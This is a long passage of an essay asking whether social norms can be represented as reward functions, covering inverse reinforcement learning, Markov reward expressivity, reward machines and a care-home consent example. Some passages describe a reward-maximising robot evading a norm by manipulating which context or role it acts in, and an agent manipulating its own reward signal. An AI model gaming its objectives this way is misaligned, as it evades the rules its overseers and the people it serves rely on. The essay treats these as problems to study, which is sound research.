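# Can social norms be represented as individual reward functions?

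## What norms and reward functions are, and three ways one could represent the other

A social norm is a standard, shared in a group, that classifies conduct as acceptable or not and that members uphold by reacting to violations. A reward function assigns a number to each step one agent takes, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of those numbers. Many proposals for teaching machines to behave well rely on reward functions, which engineers either write by hand or have a machine infer from what people do. Critics argue that norms differ in kind from rewards, and that a machine with only a reward function will either get the norms around it wrong or get them right without being able to explain its conduct. The disagreement is about ten years old, and the two sides have often argued about different things.

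For example, the residents of a care home might queue for snacks every afternoon, while staff on duty may go to the front. The rule does not apply in an emergency, such as when someone is fetching sugar for a resident with diabetes who feels faint. Anyone else who pushes in is rebuked. A robot that helps in the home has to queue when it fetches a snack for a resident who cannot walk, as that resident would, but it counts as staff on duty when a nurse sends it on an errand.

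Four features of this rule are in dispute. First, it is shared, unlike one resident's taste for orderly lines, which is not yet a norm. Second, it depends on role and situation. A nurse may walk past six people while on shift, but she would give offence by doing so on her day off, when visiting her mother. Third, it is defeasible, which means that it holds by default but gives way to exceptions or stronger norms, and nobody in the home could list every event that would suspend it. Fourth, sanctions back it. A sanction is any reaction by others, from a frown to exclusion or a fine, that marks conduct as a violation.

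Some recent work on norms focuses mainly on sanctions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on a model by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which a group first classifies acts as punishable or not. The model then has to explain how self-interested people come to punish the same acts. Punishment includes mocking, criticism and ostracism, and it comes from third parties. For example, a resident who already has her biscuit loses nothing when someone jumps the queue, but tells them off anyway. (A later section discusses whether a norm is just a stable pattern of this kind.) Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that sanctions often carry little information. When people go silent or keep their distance, a newcomer can tell that it has offended without knowing how. Many norms are also arbitrary.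 Residents might disapprove of queueing with your back to the window, for no reason that anyone remembers.

Members cannot always state their norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls a norm explicit if people can articulate it in natural language as a rule, and implicit if they have no standard wording for it shared across the community. "Staff on duty go first" is explicit. The norm for how close one may stand to the person in front is probably implicit. Norms in this sense also differ from values and moral judgments. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) says that AI alignment research often fails to specify this distinction.

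### Rewards, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers usually define rewards inside a Markov decision process, a model of a world that moves in steps. It has a set of states (the robot is third in line and there is no emergency), a set of actions (wait, push in) and a probability for each state that could come next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, describe a Markov reward in the same way: the reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the latest transition, from state s through action a to state s′. A policy, written π, is a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. The agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards:

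$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, G \mid \pi \,\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, a snack is worth 10, and two people stand ahead of the robot. If it pushes in, it gets the snack at once and earns 10. If it waits for two steps, the snack counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. A robot with this reward pushes in. Add a penalty of more than 1.9 for doing so, and waiting becomes the better policy. (A utility function is the broader notion, a numerical ranking of outcomes for one agent in which more is preferred. A discounted sum of rewards is one way to build it up over time.)

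Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation. It takes a Markov decision process without a reward function, along with recorded sequences of someone's states and actions, and returns a reward function that would explain the behaviour, typically one for which the behaviour is close to optimal. The machine can then compute a policy from the inferred reward and act on it, including in states that do not appear in the recordings. The recorded behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere "explains" any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same reward. An IRL algorithm therefore needs a further criterion for choosing between candidates.

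### How the dispute arose

The dispute began when Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) suggested, in a single hedged sentence, that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach" to building systems that acquire values as they run. The sentence appears in a long list of research topics in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the agenda behind an open letter that drew over 8,000 signatures. They argue that a powerful system acting across many domains needs values aligned with ours, and that specifying those values by hand may not be practical. Even a literal translation of an entire body of law into a utility function is far beyond current capabilities, and it would work badly anyway, because the law presupposes humans who share background values and apply it flexibly, case by case. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a different problem, since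 a capable agent may manipulate its own reward signal.

That passage describes inferring the preferences of one other actor, whereas a norm belongs to many. Its example of something hard to capture in a hand-written utility function is itself a body of norms, and the passage contains no argument that an inferred function would capture it any better.

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working model of the general idea. They assume that there is one true ethical utility function and treat it as a hidden part of the state of the world, which makes the model a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent cannot see the function, but uses observations to assign a probability to each possibility. In Cake or Death, a toy problem taken from Stuart Armstrong, the agent thinks it equally likely that baking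 people cakes is ethical and that killing them is. Baking a cake is worth 1 if cakes are right, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is right, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The agent can also ask a companion first, without penalty. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5 and killing straight away 1.5. Asking first yields 1 or 3 with equal probability, an expected value of 2, so the agent asks. Since the true function is a fixed fact about the world, the agent also gains nothing by avoiding information that might make its goal harder to reach, a fault Armstrong had found in an earlier design.

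Abel and colleagues contrast this with systems that reason from ethical rules written in logic. They object that several of those systems need every rule in advance and cannot learn a new one or act sensibly while unsure which rule is right. I think the snack queue's open-ended emergencies are the sort of case they have in mind.

The model's weakness as a representation of norms is that one person's answer, the companion's, determines what is ethical. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach the agent and what to do when teachers disagree. They suggest either having a single person take responsibility or combining everyone's preferences in some way. Neither is a shared standard like the one in the care home, where even a resident who dislikes the rule knows what it is.

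In a reply published a year later, *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that judging an act ethically involves intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals, which are hard to infer from a list of observed actions. Their running example is someone who opens a fire hydrant. Observers want to know what she meant to do and why, perhaps to put out a fire or to cool off children in a heat wave. They also want to know whether a drought restriction applied, and what she would have done on an ordinary day. They write that norms are "neither ironclad rules, nor utilities, nor even prescribed rituals". People can fulfil a norm to varying degrees and through very different acts. For example, calling a nurse for a person in pain and rushing over to hold that person's hand are both ways of attending to the pain.

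They also argue, as the next section explains, that a Markov reward cannot capture some norms about earlier events unless the state already records those events. They prefer a hybrid in which explicit norms limit the permissible actions and the agent maximises reward over those that remain. Against Abel and colleagues, they insist that a machine can learn explicit norms from observation too. Two of the three, Arnold and Scheutz, later extended their criticism to logic-based proposals like their own. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, they hold that neither logic-based nor data-based proposals had yet considered how to capture a norm's spirit, which a rigid interpretation often misses.

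*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper about intelligence that hardly touches on ethics, argues that one can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. These abilities include social intelligence, the ability to understand and interact effectively with others. Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment, and expect an agent that can anticipate and influence them to collect more reward. Such an agent may even do better than it would at an equilibrium (a pattern in which no one gains by deviating alone), because it can exploit other agents' mistakes. They mention bluffing and hiding information among the skills it might need.

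A robot of this kind would soon learn that residents scold queue-jumpers, and also which residents are asleep and so won't scold it. The hypothesis could therefore be true of social skill without settling whether the robot would follow the norm. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to the hypothesis for a different reason, disputing that a single number is enough.

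Both camps are still active. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* describes reinforcement learning as a recent trend in the design of ethical agents that abstracts away from moral philosophy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds norms into a utility function: a user's direct utility depends on the distance between the user's values and the surrounding normative environment, so departing from the norms can lower that utility. Among the critics, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists an inability to model shared norms as one of the problems with preference and utility models, and objects that a ranking of A over B does not record why someone prefers A. Wynn and colleagues extend the criticism to current training methods for language models, which they say align a model to individuals or aggregates of individuals and miss the dynamics of the group.

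### Behavioural, learnable and structural representation

The question "Can a reward function represent a norm?" has at least three meanings, and the answer can be yes for one and no for the others.

- Behavioural representation: maximising the reward yields the conduct that the norm requires.
- Learnable representation: a machine can infer the reward from realistic evidence, and the reward still gives the right conduct in new situations.
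- Structural representation: people can read the norm's parts off the reward (who, when, unless, enforced by whom) and use them to judge, explain and revise.

The snack queue passes the behavioural test fairly easily. Each state records the robot's place in line, whether it is on duty and whether there is an emergency. The robot still gets 10 for a snack, but it loses 5 whenever it steps ahead of someone, unless it is on duty or there is an emergency. With two people ahead, pushing in earns 5 and waiting earns 8.1, so the robot waits. On duty or in an emergency, going to the front earns the full 10, so it goes. The penalty has to be large enough, though. With seven people ahead, waiting earns only about 4.8, so the robot pushes in. A penalty of 10 prevents this in a queue of any length. Silver and colleagues make the general point in passing that, in principle, someone can encode any behaviour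 by choosing a reward signal to induce it. They treat this claim as much weaker than their own hypothesis, and it assumes a designer who already knows what the norm requires.

In the learnable test there is no such designer, and the robot has to learn from watching the queue for a month. It sees residents wait and people in blue tunics go to the front. There is no emergency that month, and there are few rebukes, because people rarely break a norm that works. A penalty for pushing in that exempts staff on duty would explain all of this, but so would a penalty that exempts anyone in a blue tunic, or a simple liking for standing in company. These reward functions would give different rewards when the nurse turns up in her tunic on her day off. None of them need contain anything about emergencies, so when a resident turns faint, the robot may well join the back of the queue for the juice.

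Arnold and colleagues also see gaps in the evidence available to a learner that only watches. It cannot choose which situations it sees, and people have norms partly so that nobody needs to try forbidden acts to find out about them. The people it watches may also behave badly. In their example, an agent in a shop can pay 30 dollars for a trinket that is worth 60 to it, or walk out without paying and risk a penalty of 100. Buying gains it 30, while stealing gains it 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. If that chance is below roughly 30 per cent, the agent steals, and a machine that infers a reward from its behaviour learns to shoplift. Defenders of rewards need not rely on watching alone, though. Abel and colleagues expect their agent to learn from human feedback and language as well, and a nurse could tell the robot about emergencies.

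Suppose the robot learns the right number for every transition, and a resident asks why it is standing where it is. Arnold and colleagues, who also use queueing as an example, distinguish accounts of how the machine learned the behaviour, of its purpose ("I am standing in line for a ticket") and of the norm ("this is how a line works"). The numbers may support an answer about the purpose, but they don't distinguish a penalty for wronging the people in line from an equal penalty for spilling the juice. Because they score only the robot's own steps, they also don't determine whether a visitor who pushes in has done wrong, or who ought to tell him so. If the home decides that volunteers may go to the front as well, its manager can add one word to a written rule, while an engineer with a table of learned numbers has to find every entry that involves a volunteer or train the robot again.

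How much of a norm someone can read from a reward function depends on how the function is written. If an engineer codes the penalty as "pushed in, not on duty, no emergency", much of the norm is readable in that line. A neural network could compute the same numbers, making it mathematically the same reward function, without the norm being readable in it at all. A defender of rewards can therefore meet part of the structural demand by insisting on readable code, but a critic can answer that the code is readable because the engineer has written a norm into it.

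## Norms that depend on what happened earlier

The penalty for pushing in at the snack queue depends only on present facts, namely who stands where, who is on duty, and whether there is an emergency. Many other norms also depend on the past. A resident who said "leave me alone" ten minutes ago still wants peace, although she is silent now. Whoever borrowed the wheelchair has to bring it back. The most mathematical objection to inverse reinforcement learning is that a Markov reward can support such norms only if the state records the earlier event.

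### The three-state example

Arnold and colleagues describe an abstract world with three states, s0, s1 and s2, and two norms. It exactly matches a floor plan in which s0 is the kitchen, s1 the corridor and s2 the lounge. The kitchen and the lounge each have a single exit, into the corridor (action a0). In the corridor, the robot can turn towards the lounge (a1) or the kitchen (a2). Under one norm, a robot that leaves the kitchen must go through the corridor to the lounge. Under the other, a robot that leaves the lounge must go into the corridor and must not then go straight back into the lounge.

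A compliant robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the lounge, passing through the corridor each way. The corridor is always state s1, but the correct action there alternates between a1 and a2.

Arnold and colleagues rely on a standard theorem, that for any Markov reward some stationary deterministic policy (one fixed action per state) is optimal. In this world a direct proof is just as short. Every trip from the corridor and back takes two steps, and there are only two possible trips, one to the lounge and one to the kitchen. They earn

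$$A = R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma R(s_2,a_0,s_1)$$

$$B = R(s_1,a_2,s_0) + \gamma R(s_0,a_0,s_1)$$

After either trip, the robot is back in the corridor with the same prospects as before. It therefore does best to visit the lounge every time if A is larger than B, and the kitchen every time if B is larger. If they are equal, the order of the trips makes no difference.

No Markov reward over these three states makes the compliant behaviour the only optimum, though compliance can still be one of several optima. A constant reward, for example, makes A and B equal, so the compliant shuttle is optimal, but so is going in and out of the lounge all day.

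Arnold and colleagues add that any stationary policy breaks the norms half the time, but that figure depends on what one counts. A robot that always turns towards the lounge is right on its first trip and wrong on every later visit to the corridor, and the corridor accounts for half of all steps. A robot that chooses at random can do better. If it turns towards the lounge with probability x, it complies in the long run on a fraction 2x(1−x) of its visits to the corridor. This fraction reaches its maximum of one half when x is one half.

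In a real home the robot would probably carry a full tray out of the kitchen and an empty one out of the lounge. If the state records whether the tray is full, a Markov reward can pick out the shuttle. Arnold and colleagues expect the objection that this makes the example contrived. They reply that an agent ready for every conceivable norm would need its entire history in each state, so it would never enter the same state twice and could not generalise from one state to another.

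### The consent experiment

A year later, Kasenberg and colleagues tested the objection on a less artificial case. A robot looks after someone who is ill and should give care if and only if the person wants it. At each step, the person signals consent with probability 0.1 and signals its withdrawal with probability 0.1. Their preference stays the same between signals, so the robot has to remember the last one.

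The state records three facts: whether the robot gave care on the previous step, whether the person is giving consent now, and whether they are withdrawing it now. The two signals never occur together, so there are six states. In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. A standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward from them, and the policy computed from that reward ran for another 30 episodes of 30 steps. In every trial, the policy took the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps, while choosing between the two actions at random would be wrong on about half.

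Kasenberg and colleagues say they left the person's current preference out of the state. The learner therefore lacked the one fact the norm depends on, so a poor result was to be expected.

The omission is also less complete than it looks. The state still records the robot's own last action, and for a robot that has complied so far, that action shows what the person wants. "Obey a signal if there is one, and otherwise do what you did last time" is a stationary policy over the six states, and it complies with the norm. A Markov reward for it is easy to write down:

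- 1 for giving care on a consent signal
- 1 for withholding care on a withdrawal signal
- 1 for repeating the last action when there is no signal

Every policy that maximises this reward complies with the norm. A Markov reward can therefore produce the right behaviour in this world, although it cannot in the three-state one.

The learner probably failed because of the form of its reward. Kasenberg and colleagues gave the learner one feature per state, so its reward could score states but not the match between a signal and the action that followed. The robot's choice affects only whether the next state is one where care was given, since the next signal is random regardless. If those states score higher on average, the robot does best by always giving care, and otherwise by always withholding it. A robot that does the same thing all day is wrong about half the time, which is consistent with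 the results.

The repeat-yourself reward is still a poor representation of consent, because it produces the right conduct only as long as the robot makes no mistakes. If the robot once washes a person who has refused, it earns the reward on the next step for continuing, and it will continue until the next signal, five steps later on average. The reward also depends on the state recording the last action. Without that record, the robot could obey signals as they came, but it would have to guess on the 80 per cent of steps without one, and it would be wrong on about 40 per cent of all steps.

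### Which tasks have a Markov reward

Two toy worlds don't show how common the problem is. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, took up the general question. (David Abel and Michael Littman had also worked on the 2016 model with the hidden ethical utility function.) They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and wants a reward function that makes a learning agent, Bob, carry it out. A task can take any of three forms:

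- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- a partial ranking of policies, in which some may remain uncompared
- a partial ranking of trajectories, that is, of records of states and actions of a fixed length

A reward function realises the task if the policies' expected sums of reward from the start meet the task's requirements. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy must earn strictly less. This type of task is the closest to a norm, since norms usually permit several ways of behaving and rule out the rest.

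By the main theorem, each of the three forms has some environment and some task that no Markov reward realises. The shuttle in the corridor is an example of the third form. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen and makes two trips from the corridor. Ranking "lounge, then kitchen" above "lounge twice" requires B to exceed A, and ranking it above "kitchen twice" requires A to exceed B, so no Markov reward can do both.

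One of their own examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take each action in exactly one state. Swap the names of the actions in one state and this becomes a familiar convention. A robot passes through two halls every day and can keep left or right in each. Residents don't care which side it chooses, provided that it is the same in both. Write L₁ and R₁ for what the robot earns by keeping left or right in the first hall, and L₂ and R₂ for the second, with any discounting already included. Then

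$$(L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2) = (L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2)$$

The two acceptable policies together earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones, so at least one acceptable policy must earn no more than an unacceptable one. A reward function could single out "always left" or "always right", but it cannot permit both and nothing else. Here, too, a little memory solves the problem, because if the state records which side the robot kept to in the first hall, the reward function can favor keeping to the same side in the second.

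Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for any finite environment and any task of the three forms, finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it first lists the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action. It then computes how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less, so that a policy's value is a linear function of the unknown rewards. The algorithm then searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value lower by at least some margin ε, making ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, it returns the rewards, and otherwise it reports that none exist. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

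They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not norms, so these shares don't apply to the care home, but they are evidence that Markov rewards can fail outside specially built examples. More sets, though still not all, can be expressed if the acceptable policies only have to be nearly optimal and better than all the others.

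Another of their theorems matters for norms because people follow the same norms in different places. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. So an engineer may find one reward that represents a norm in the care home and another that represents it in a hospital, but there may be no reward that represents it in both.

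The algorithm can't help someone who doesn't yet know the norm, because Alice has to supply a full model of the environment and the complete list of acceptable policies. With four states and three actions, she has to sort 81 deterministic policies. If she can do that, she has already answered the question that inverse reinforcement learning is meant to answer.

The theorem also covers only Markov rewards, which ignore history, so it doesn't rule out the most obvious reply, that rewards could depend on history. Abel and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and they doubted that rewards over whole histories are reasonable to learn, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

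### Adding the history to the state

Defenders of reward functions can answer that the state left out relevant information. If the right action depends on the last consent signal, the state should include that signal.

A reward machine is one tidy way to keep track of earlier events. It is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes it in detail. It has a finite set U of memory states (called nodes below, to distinguish them from the environment's states), a starting node, a rule that determines the next node after each event, and a rule that sets the reward at each node. A labelling function translates what happens in the environment into events that the machine can process, such as "the person gave consent".

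The consent norm needs two nodes, "wanted" and "not wanted". The machine starts in "not wanted". At every step, it first updates its node, then gives a reward of 1 for the act that matches the node and 0 for the other.

| Node before | Signal at this step | Node after | Act that earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not wanted | none, or withdrawal | Not wanted | no care |
| Not wanted | consent | Wanted | care |
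| Wanted | none, or consent | Wanted | care |
| Wanted | withdrawal | Not wanted | no care |

The robot now plans over pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a node, a combination called a product. The experiment's six states become at most twelve. The reward is non-Markov over the original states, since giving care in silence earns 1 on some occasions and 0 on others. It is Markov over the pairs, so the ordinary methods for finding an optimal policy apply. The machine's memory depends only on the person's signals, so a mistake by the robot doesn't perpetuate itself. If the robot washes a person who has refused, the node is still "not wanted" and the robot earns a reward at the next step only for stopping.

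Kasenberg and colleagues, on the other side of the argument, use the same construction. They write a norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, convert it into an automaton by a standard procedure, and form the product of the automaton and the environment. The automaton stores exactly as much of the past as the robot needs to tell whether it is complying. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that designers can write a specification in various languages and have software translate it into a reward machine. The two camps nearly agree on this point, since a reward machine for consent and the automaton for a temporal-logic norm about consent store the same fact.

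Reward machines have finite memory, and they can distinguish two histories only if a regular expression can, that is, a pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. A reward machine can represent "at most two biscuits each" because it only needs to track whether each resident has taken none, one or two. A norm that residents must return favours one for one, however many they have received, would require unlimited counting, which is impossible with a fixed number of nodes.

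With unlimited memory even that restriction disappears. Let the state be the entire history h, everything that has happened so far, and let

$$R(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the norm permits act } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that always complies receives a reward of 1 at each step, for a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. This is the highest possible total. An agent with any chance of breaking the norm receives less in expectation, because it may lose at least one of those rewards. The optimal behaviours are therefore exactly the ones that comply with the norm.

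The argument requires that some permitted act is always available and that the norm classifies each act as permitted or forbidden when it is done. Conflicts between norms can prevent the first. "Bring the wheelchair back some day" fails the second because it has no deadline, so someone who never returns the wheelchair breaks the norm, but at no particular moment. For norms that meet both conditions, the reward always works, and the argument from history fails in the behavioural sense. Later sections discuss how much a lapse should weigh against the robot's other goals and whether a reward of this kind is empty.

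The difficulty returns when the norm has to be learned. A table with a separate number for each history is useless to a learner, because almost every history it meets is new. In the consent case, each step brings consent, withdrawal or silence, so 30 steps allow 3³⁰ sequences of signals, about 200 trillion. The experiment's 30 demonstrations cover at most 30 of them. Reducing all those sequences to two nodes makes the problem manageable, but a person or an algorithm has to find that reduction.

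### Finding out what to remember

Kasenberg and colleagues argue that state augmentation, which adds information about the past to the state, requires one of three assumptions. The first is that the designers will foresee every fact about the past that could matter morally. But knowing what will be relevant to an unknown norm is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm", they write, and would make inverse reinforcement learning unnecessary. The second is that the state will contain whole trajectories, which they call intractable because no trajectory ever recurs. The third is that the learner will have a mechanism that adjusts the state as it learns each norm. They accept that such a mechanism could work, and mention recurrent neural networks as a candidate, but object that the result would be hard to interpret.

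In their answer to the first assumption, they exaggerate how close knowing what to store is to knowing the norm. Suppose a designer stores only the last consent signal. The robot could still follow any of four rules: give care when the person consented, give care when they refused, always give it, or never give it. Watching a nurse for an afternoon would settle which is right. Designers can also store more than they need on purpose. Even without a particular norm in mind, it is sensible to record who arrived first, who spoke last, what the robot has promised and what it has borrowed.

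Recording more facts about the past makes learning harder, though. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, and the learner needs enough evidence to find out which of the ten matter. No list of such facts will be complete, either. For example, the home might keep the lounge television off on the day after a resident dies. If the designer didn't think to record deaths, the robot cannot learn this norm however long it watches.

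Much therefore depends on whether a machine can discover for itself what to remember. Arnold and colleagues call this discovery "moral splitting", which means separating states that look identical but have morally different pasts. They expected it to lie outside inverse reinforcement learning, but recent work has brought much of it into that framework. Most earlier methods for learning reward machines relied on the learner observing the rewards, so a robot that sees only conduct could not use them. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) also describes several of those methods as fragile when rewards are noisy, as they would be if a learner treated people's frowns as rewards.

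*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to learn a reward machine without observing rewards. The method takes as input a model of the environment, the events to track, and what an expert does after each sequence of events, but not the rewards or the machine's nodes. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. For example, a nurse who gives care in one silent moment and withholds it in another that looks the same must be remembering something. The method collects such pairs of histories, and a solver searches for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then fills in the rewards.

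A second paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), also removes the list of events. The learner works out which states to group together and needs only an upper limit on the number of nodes. In one test, a robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. In another, it carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. In both tests, the learner recovered the right machine and grouping of cells, apart from their names, from the expert's choices after histories of up to nine steps.

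They also prove that the learner never needs histories longer than |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of states and u is the maximum number of nodes. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of environment state and machine nodes, so any longer history must repeat a combination. Removing the steps between the repeats doesn't change where either machine ends up. Any disagreement between the machines can therefore be found with a history within the bound. For the patrol, with 16 cells and four nodes, the bound is 256 steps, although nine were enough.

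These results weaken the rejoinder considerably, because the learner worked out which part of the past mattered from conduct alone. However, the conditions are demanding. Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally, in a technical sense that includes some randomness, and that the learner knows the exact probability of each of the expert's actions after each history. They call the work a foundational step and leave open how robust it is to limited data. Even on 16 cells, nine steps of history produced 414 million telling pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. A version that asks what the expert would do after a few well-chosen histories needed about 0.15 gigabytes and half as much time, but to use it, a robot in a care home would have to be able to ask the nurses about hypothetical cases. *FORM* (2025) likewise reports that learning a reward machine quickly becomes unfeasible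 as the number of nodes and observable events grows.

An example from the 2025 paper shows a difficulty that more computing power would not remove. A robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then in another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement on the way. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets a small reward once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so the expert moves at random. Success and irreparable failure therefore look the same to an observer, and more than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fit the expert's behaviour. Norms have a partial remedy, because people who have broken one often behave differently afterwards. They apologise, for example, or return the wheelchair with a gift. When they don't, a learner that only watches cannot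 tell a violation from compliance.

### Learners with memory

Neural networks offer another way around the problem, since many can process whole sequences. Kasenberg and colleagues were right that no trajectory recurs, but this rules out only a learner that keeps a separate entry for each trajectory. A network uses the same parameters for all histories and can treat a new one like similar ones in its training data. A recurrent network does this by updating a fixed-size summary of the past at every step. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, which deals with planning under uncertainty, describes this sort of summary as the typical remedy for a history that grows with time.

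The consent norm requires one bit of memory. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) directly tests how well networks learn to keep one. The networks trained on strings made of three instructions. "Write" stores a 0 or a 1, "ignore" comes with a digit that doesn't matter, and "read" requires the digit from the latest "write". Writing corresponds to a consent signal, ignoring to a step without one, and reading to the moment when the robot must act. In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", which is close to the share of steps without a signal in the consent experiment. The test strings had much rarer or much more frequent signals.

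A small LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no mistakes in any of 100 training runs. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, learned the task almost perfectly but kept making occasional errors, over short stretches as well as long ones. They did so despite having twenty times as much training data as the LSTM, and although a two-layer transformer can in principle do the task without error. The best remedies that Liu and colleagues tried cut the errors by a factor of about ten but never removed them all. Those transformers were small by current standards, and the off-the-shelf language models in the same study had around ten billion parameters, so we can infer little from these error rates about the systems of 2026. Occasional errors still matter, because a robot that remembers a refusal 999 times in 1,000 does very well on average but commits an assault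 the one time it forgets.

The recurrent network learned what to store from examples, without being given a rule, so for a norm as simple as consent, nobody has to know the norm first to know what to store. The network did need examples in which the relevant past varied, each labelled with the right answer. Consent changes several times an hour, so such examples are plentiful. But the rule about the television after a death, like the emergencies at the snack queue, may not come up once in a month of observation. People usually tell newcomers about such rules, and engineers have begun to work on something similar. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns a description of a task in ordinary language into a reward machine. The norm then comes from a sentence rather than from a reward inferred from conduct.

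A reward machine is far easier to inspect than the hidden units of an LSTM, and a nurse could check the four rows of the consent table in a minute. When the machine is learned, though, the nodes and groups of states have no names. The warehouse learner put the four cells of the danger zone in their own group, but its output has no label showing that they are dangerous, or to whom.

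## Norms that depend on role, situation and available options

Putting more into the state helps with roles as well as with history. When a nurse on shift walks to the front of the snack queue, nobody minds, but a visitor who does the same gets told off. A reward that scores only the movement gives both the same number and is wrong about one of them, so the role has to be an input. Write ρ for the role in which the robot is acting, and leave emergencies aside:

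$$R(s,a,\rho) = 10\,\text{snack}(s,a) - w\,\text{push}(s,a) + v\,\text{push}(s,a)\,\text{duty}(\rho)$$

Here "snack" is 1 if the robot gets a snack, "push" is 1 if it steps ahead of someone, and "duty" is 1 if it is acting as staff on duty. Each is 0 otherwise. With w and v both set to 10, staff on duty lose nothing by stepping ahead of someone, and everyone else loses 10.

A machine that learns w and v by watching only visitors cannot determine v. "Duty" is 0 at every recorded step, so v = 10 fits the recordings exactly as well as v = 0 or v = −50. Many learning methods break such ties by keeping the weights small, which sets v to 0, and the learned reward does not show that this value was a guess. Suppose the machine has learned w = 10, and a nurse sends the robot for juice while seven people are waiting. Going to the front earns 10 − 10 = 0 and waiting earns about 4.8, so the robot joins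 the back of the queue.

A defender of rewards can say that the learner should have stayed uncertain about which candidate reward was right. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman built an agent in 2016 that can ask a companion when it is unsure. A similar agent could work out that the candidate rewards agree about visitors but disagree about nurses, and check before joining the queue. This is a good reply if someone has made the role an input. Otherwise the formula lacks the role variable v, and the agent has nothing to ask about. But roles are easier to anticipate than relevant past events, because a care home has a short list of roles and usually a rota.

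A system with the right rewards for every role can still misbehave by choosing its role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses rewards of the form R(s, c), where c is a context, such as a user's instruction. Within one context, the system pursues the right task. But it adds up its rewards across contexts, so it gains by entering contexts with high rewards and staying in them, for example by persuading users to give it easier instructions.

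The snack robot has an incentive of this kind. Suppose a resident asks it for a snack when seven people are waiting, so queueing would earn 4.8. If the robot can spend one step getting a nurse to send it instead, it can go to the front on the next step and earn 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it looks for a nurse. Most people at the home would say it was evading the queue's rule, even though it follows that rule both when a resident sends it and when a nurse does.

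The simplest remedy is to give the robot no influence over its errands, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that context-sensitive rewards may be adequate for systems with such narrow limits. For systems with a wider reach, they propose incomplete preferences, where the system compares two courses of events only if both contain the same contexts at the same times, and otherwise has no preference between them. A single reward function cannot represent such incomplete preferences, because any two totals are comparable. They say it remains unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale. The bare compliance reward from the previous section, which gives 1 for each permitted act, also removes the robot's incentive to influence its errands, since every role offers the same maximum reward. But a robot with only that reward has no reason to fetch a snack unless some norm obliges it to.

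### Computing the reward from the norm

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) write norms in terms of roles and have software compute the rewards from them, which is the opposite direction from inverse reinforcement learning.

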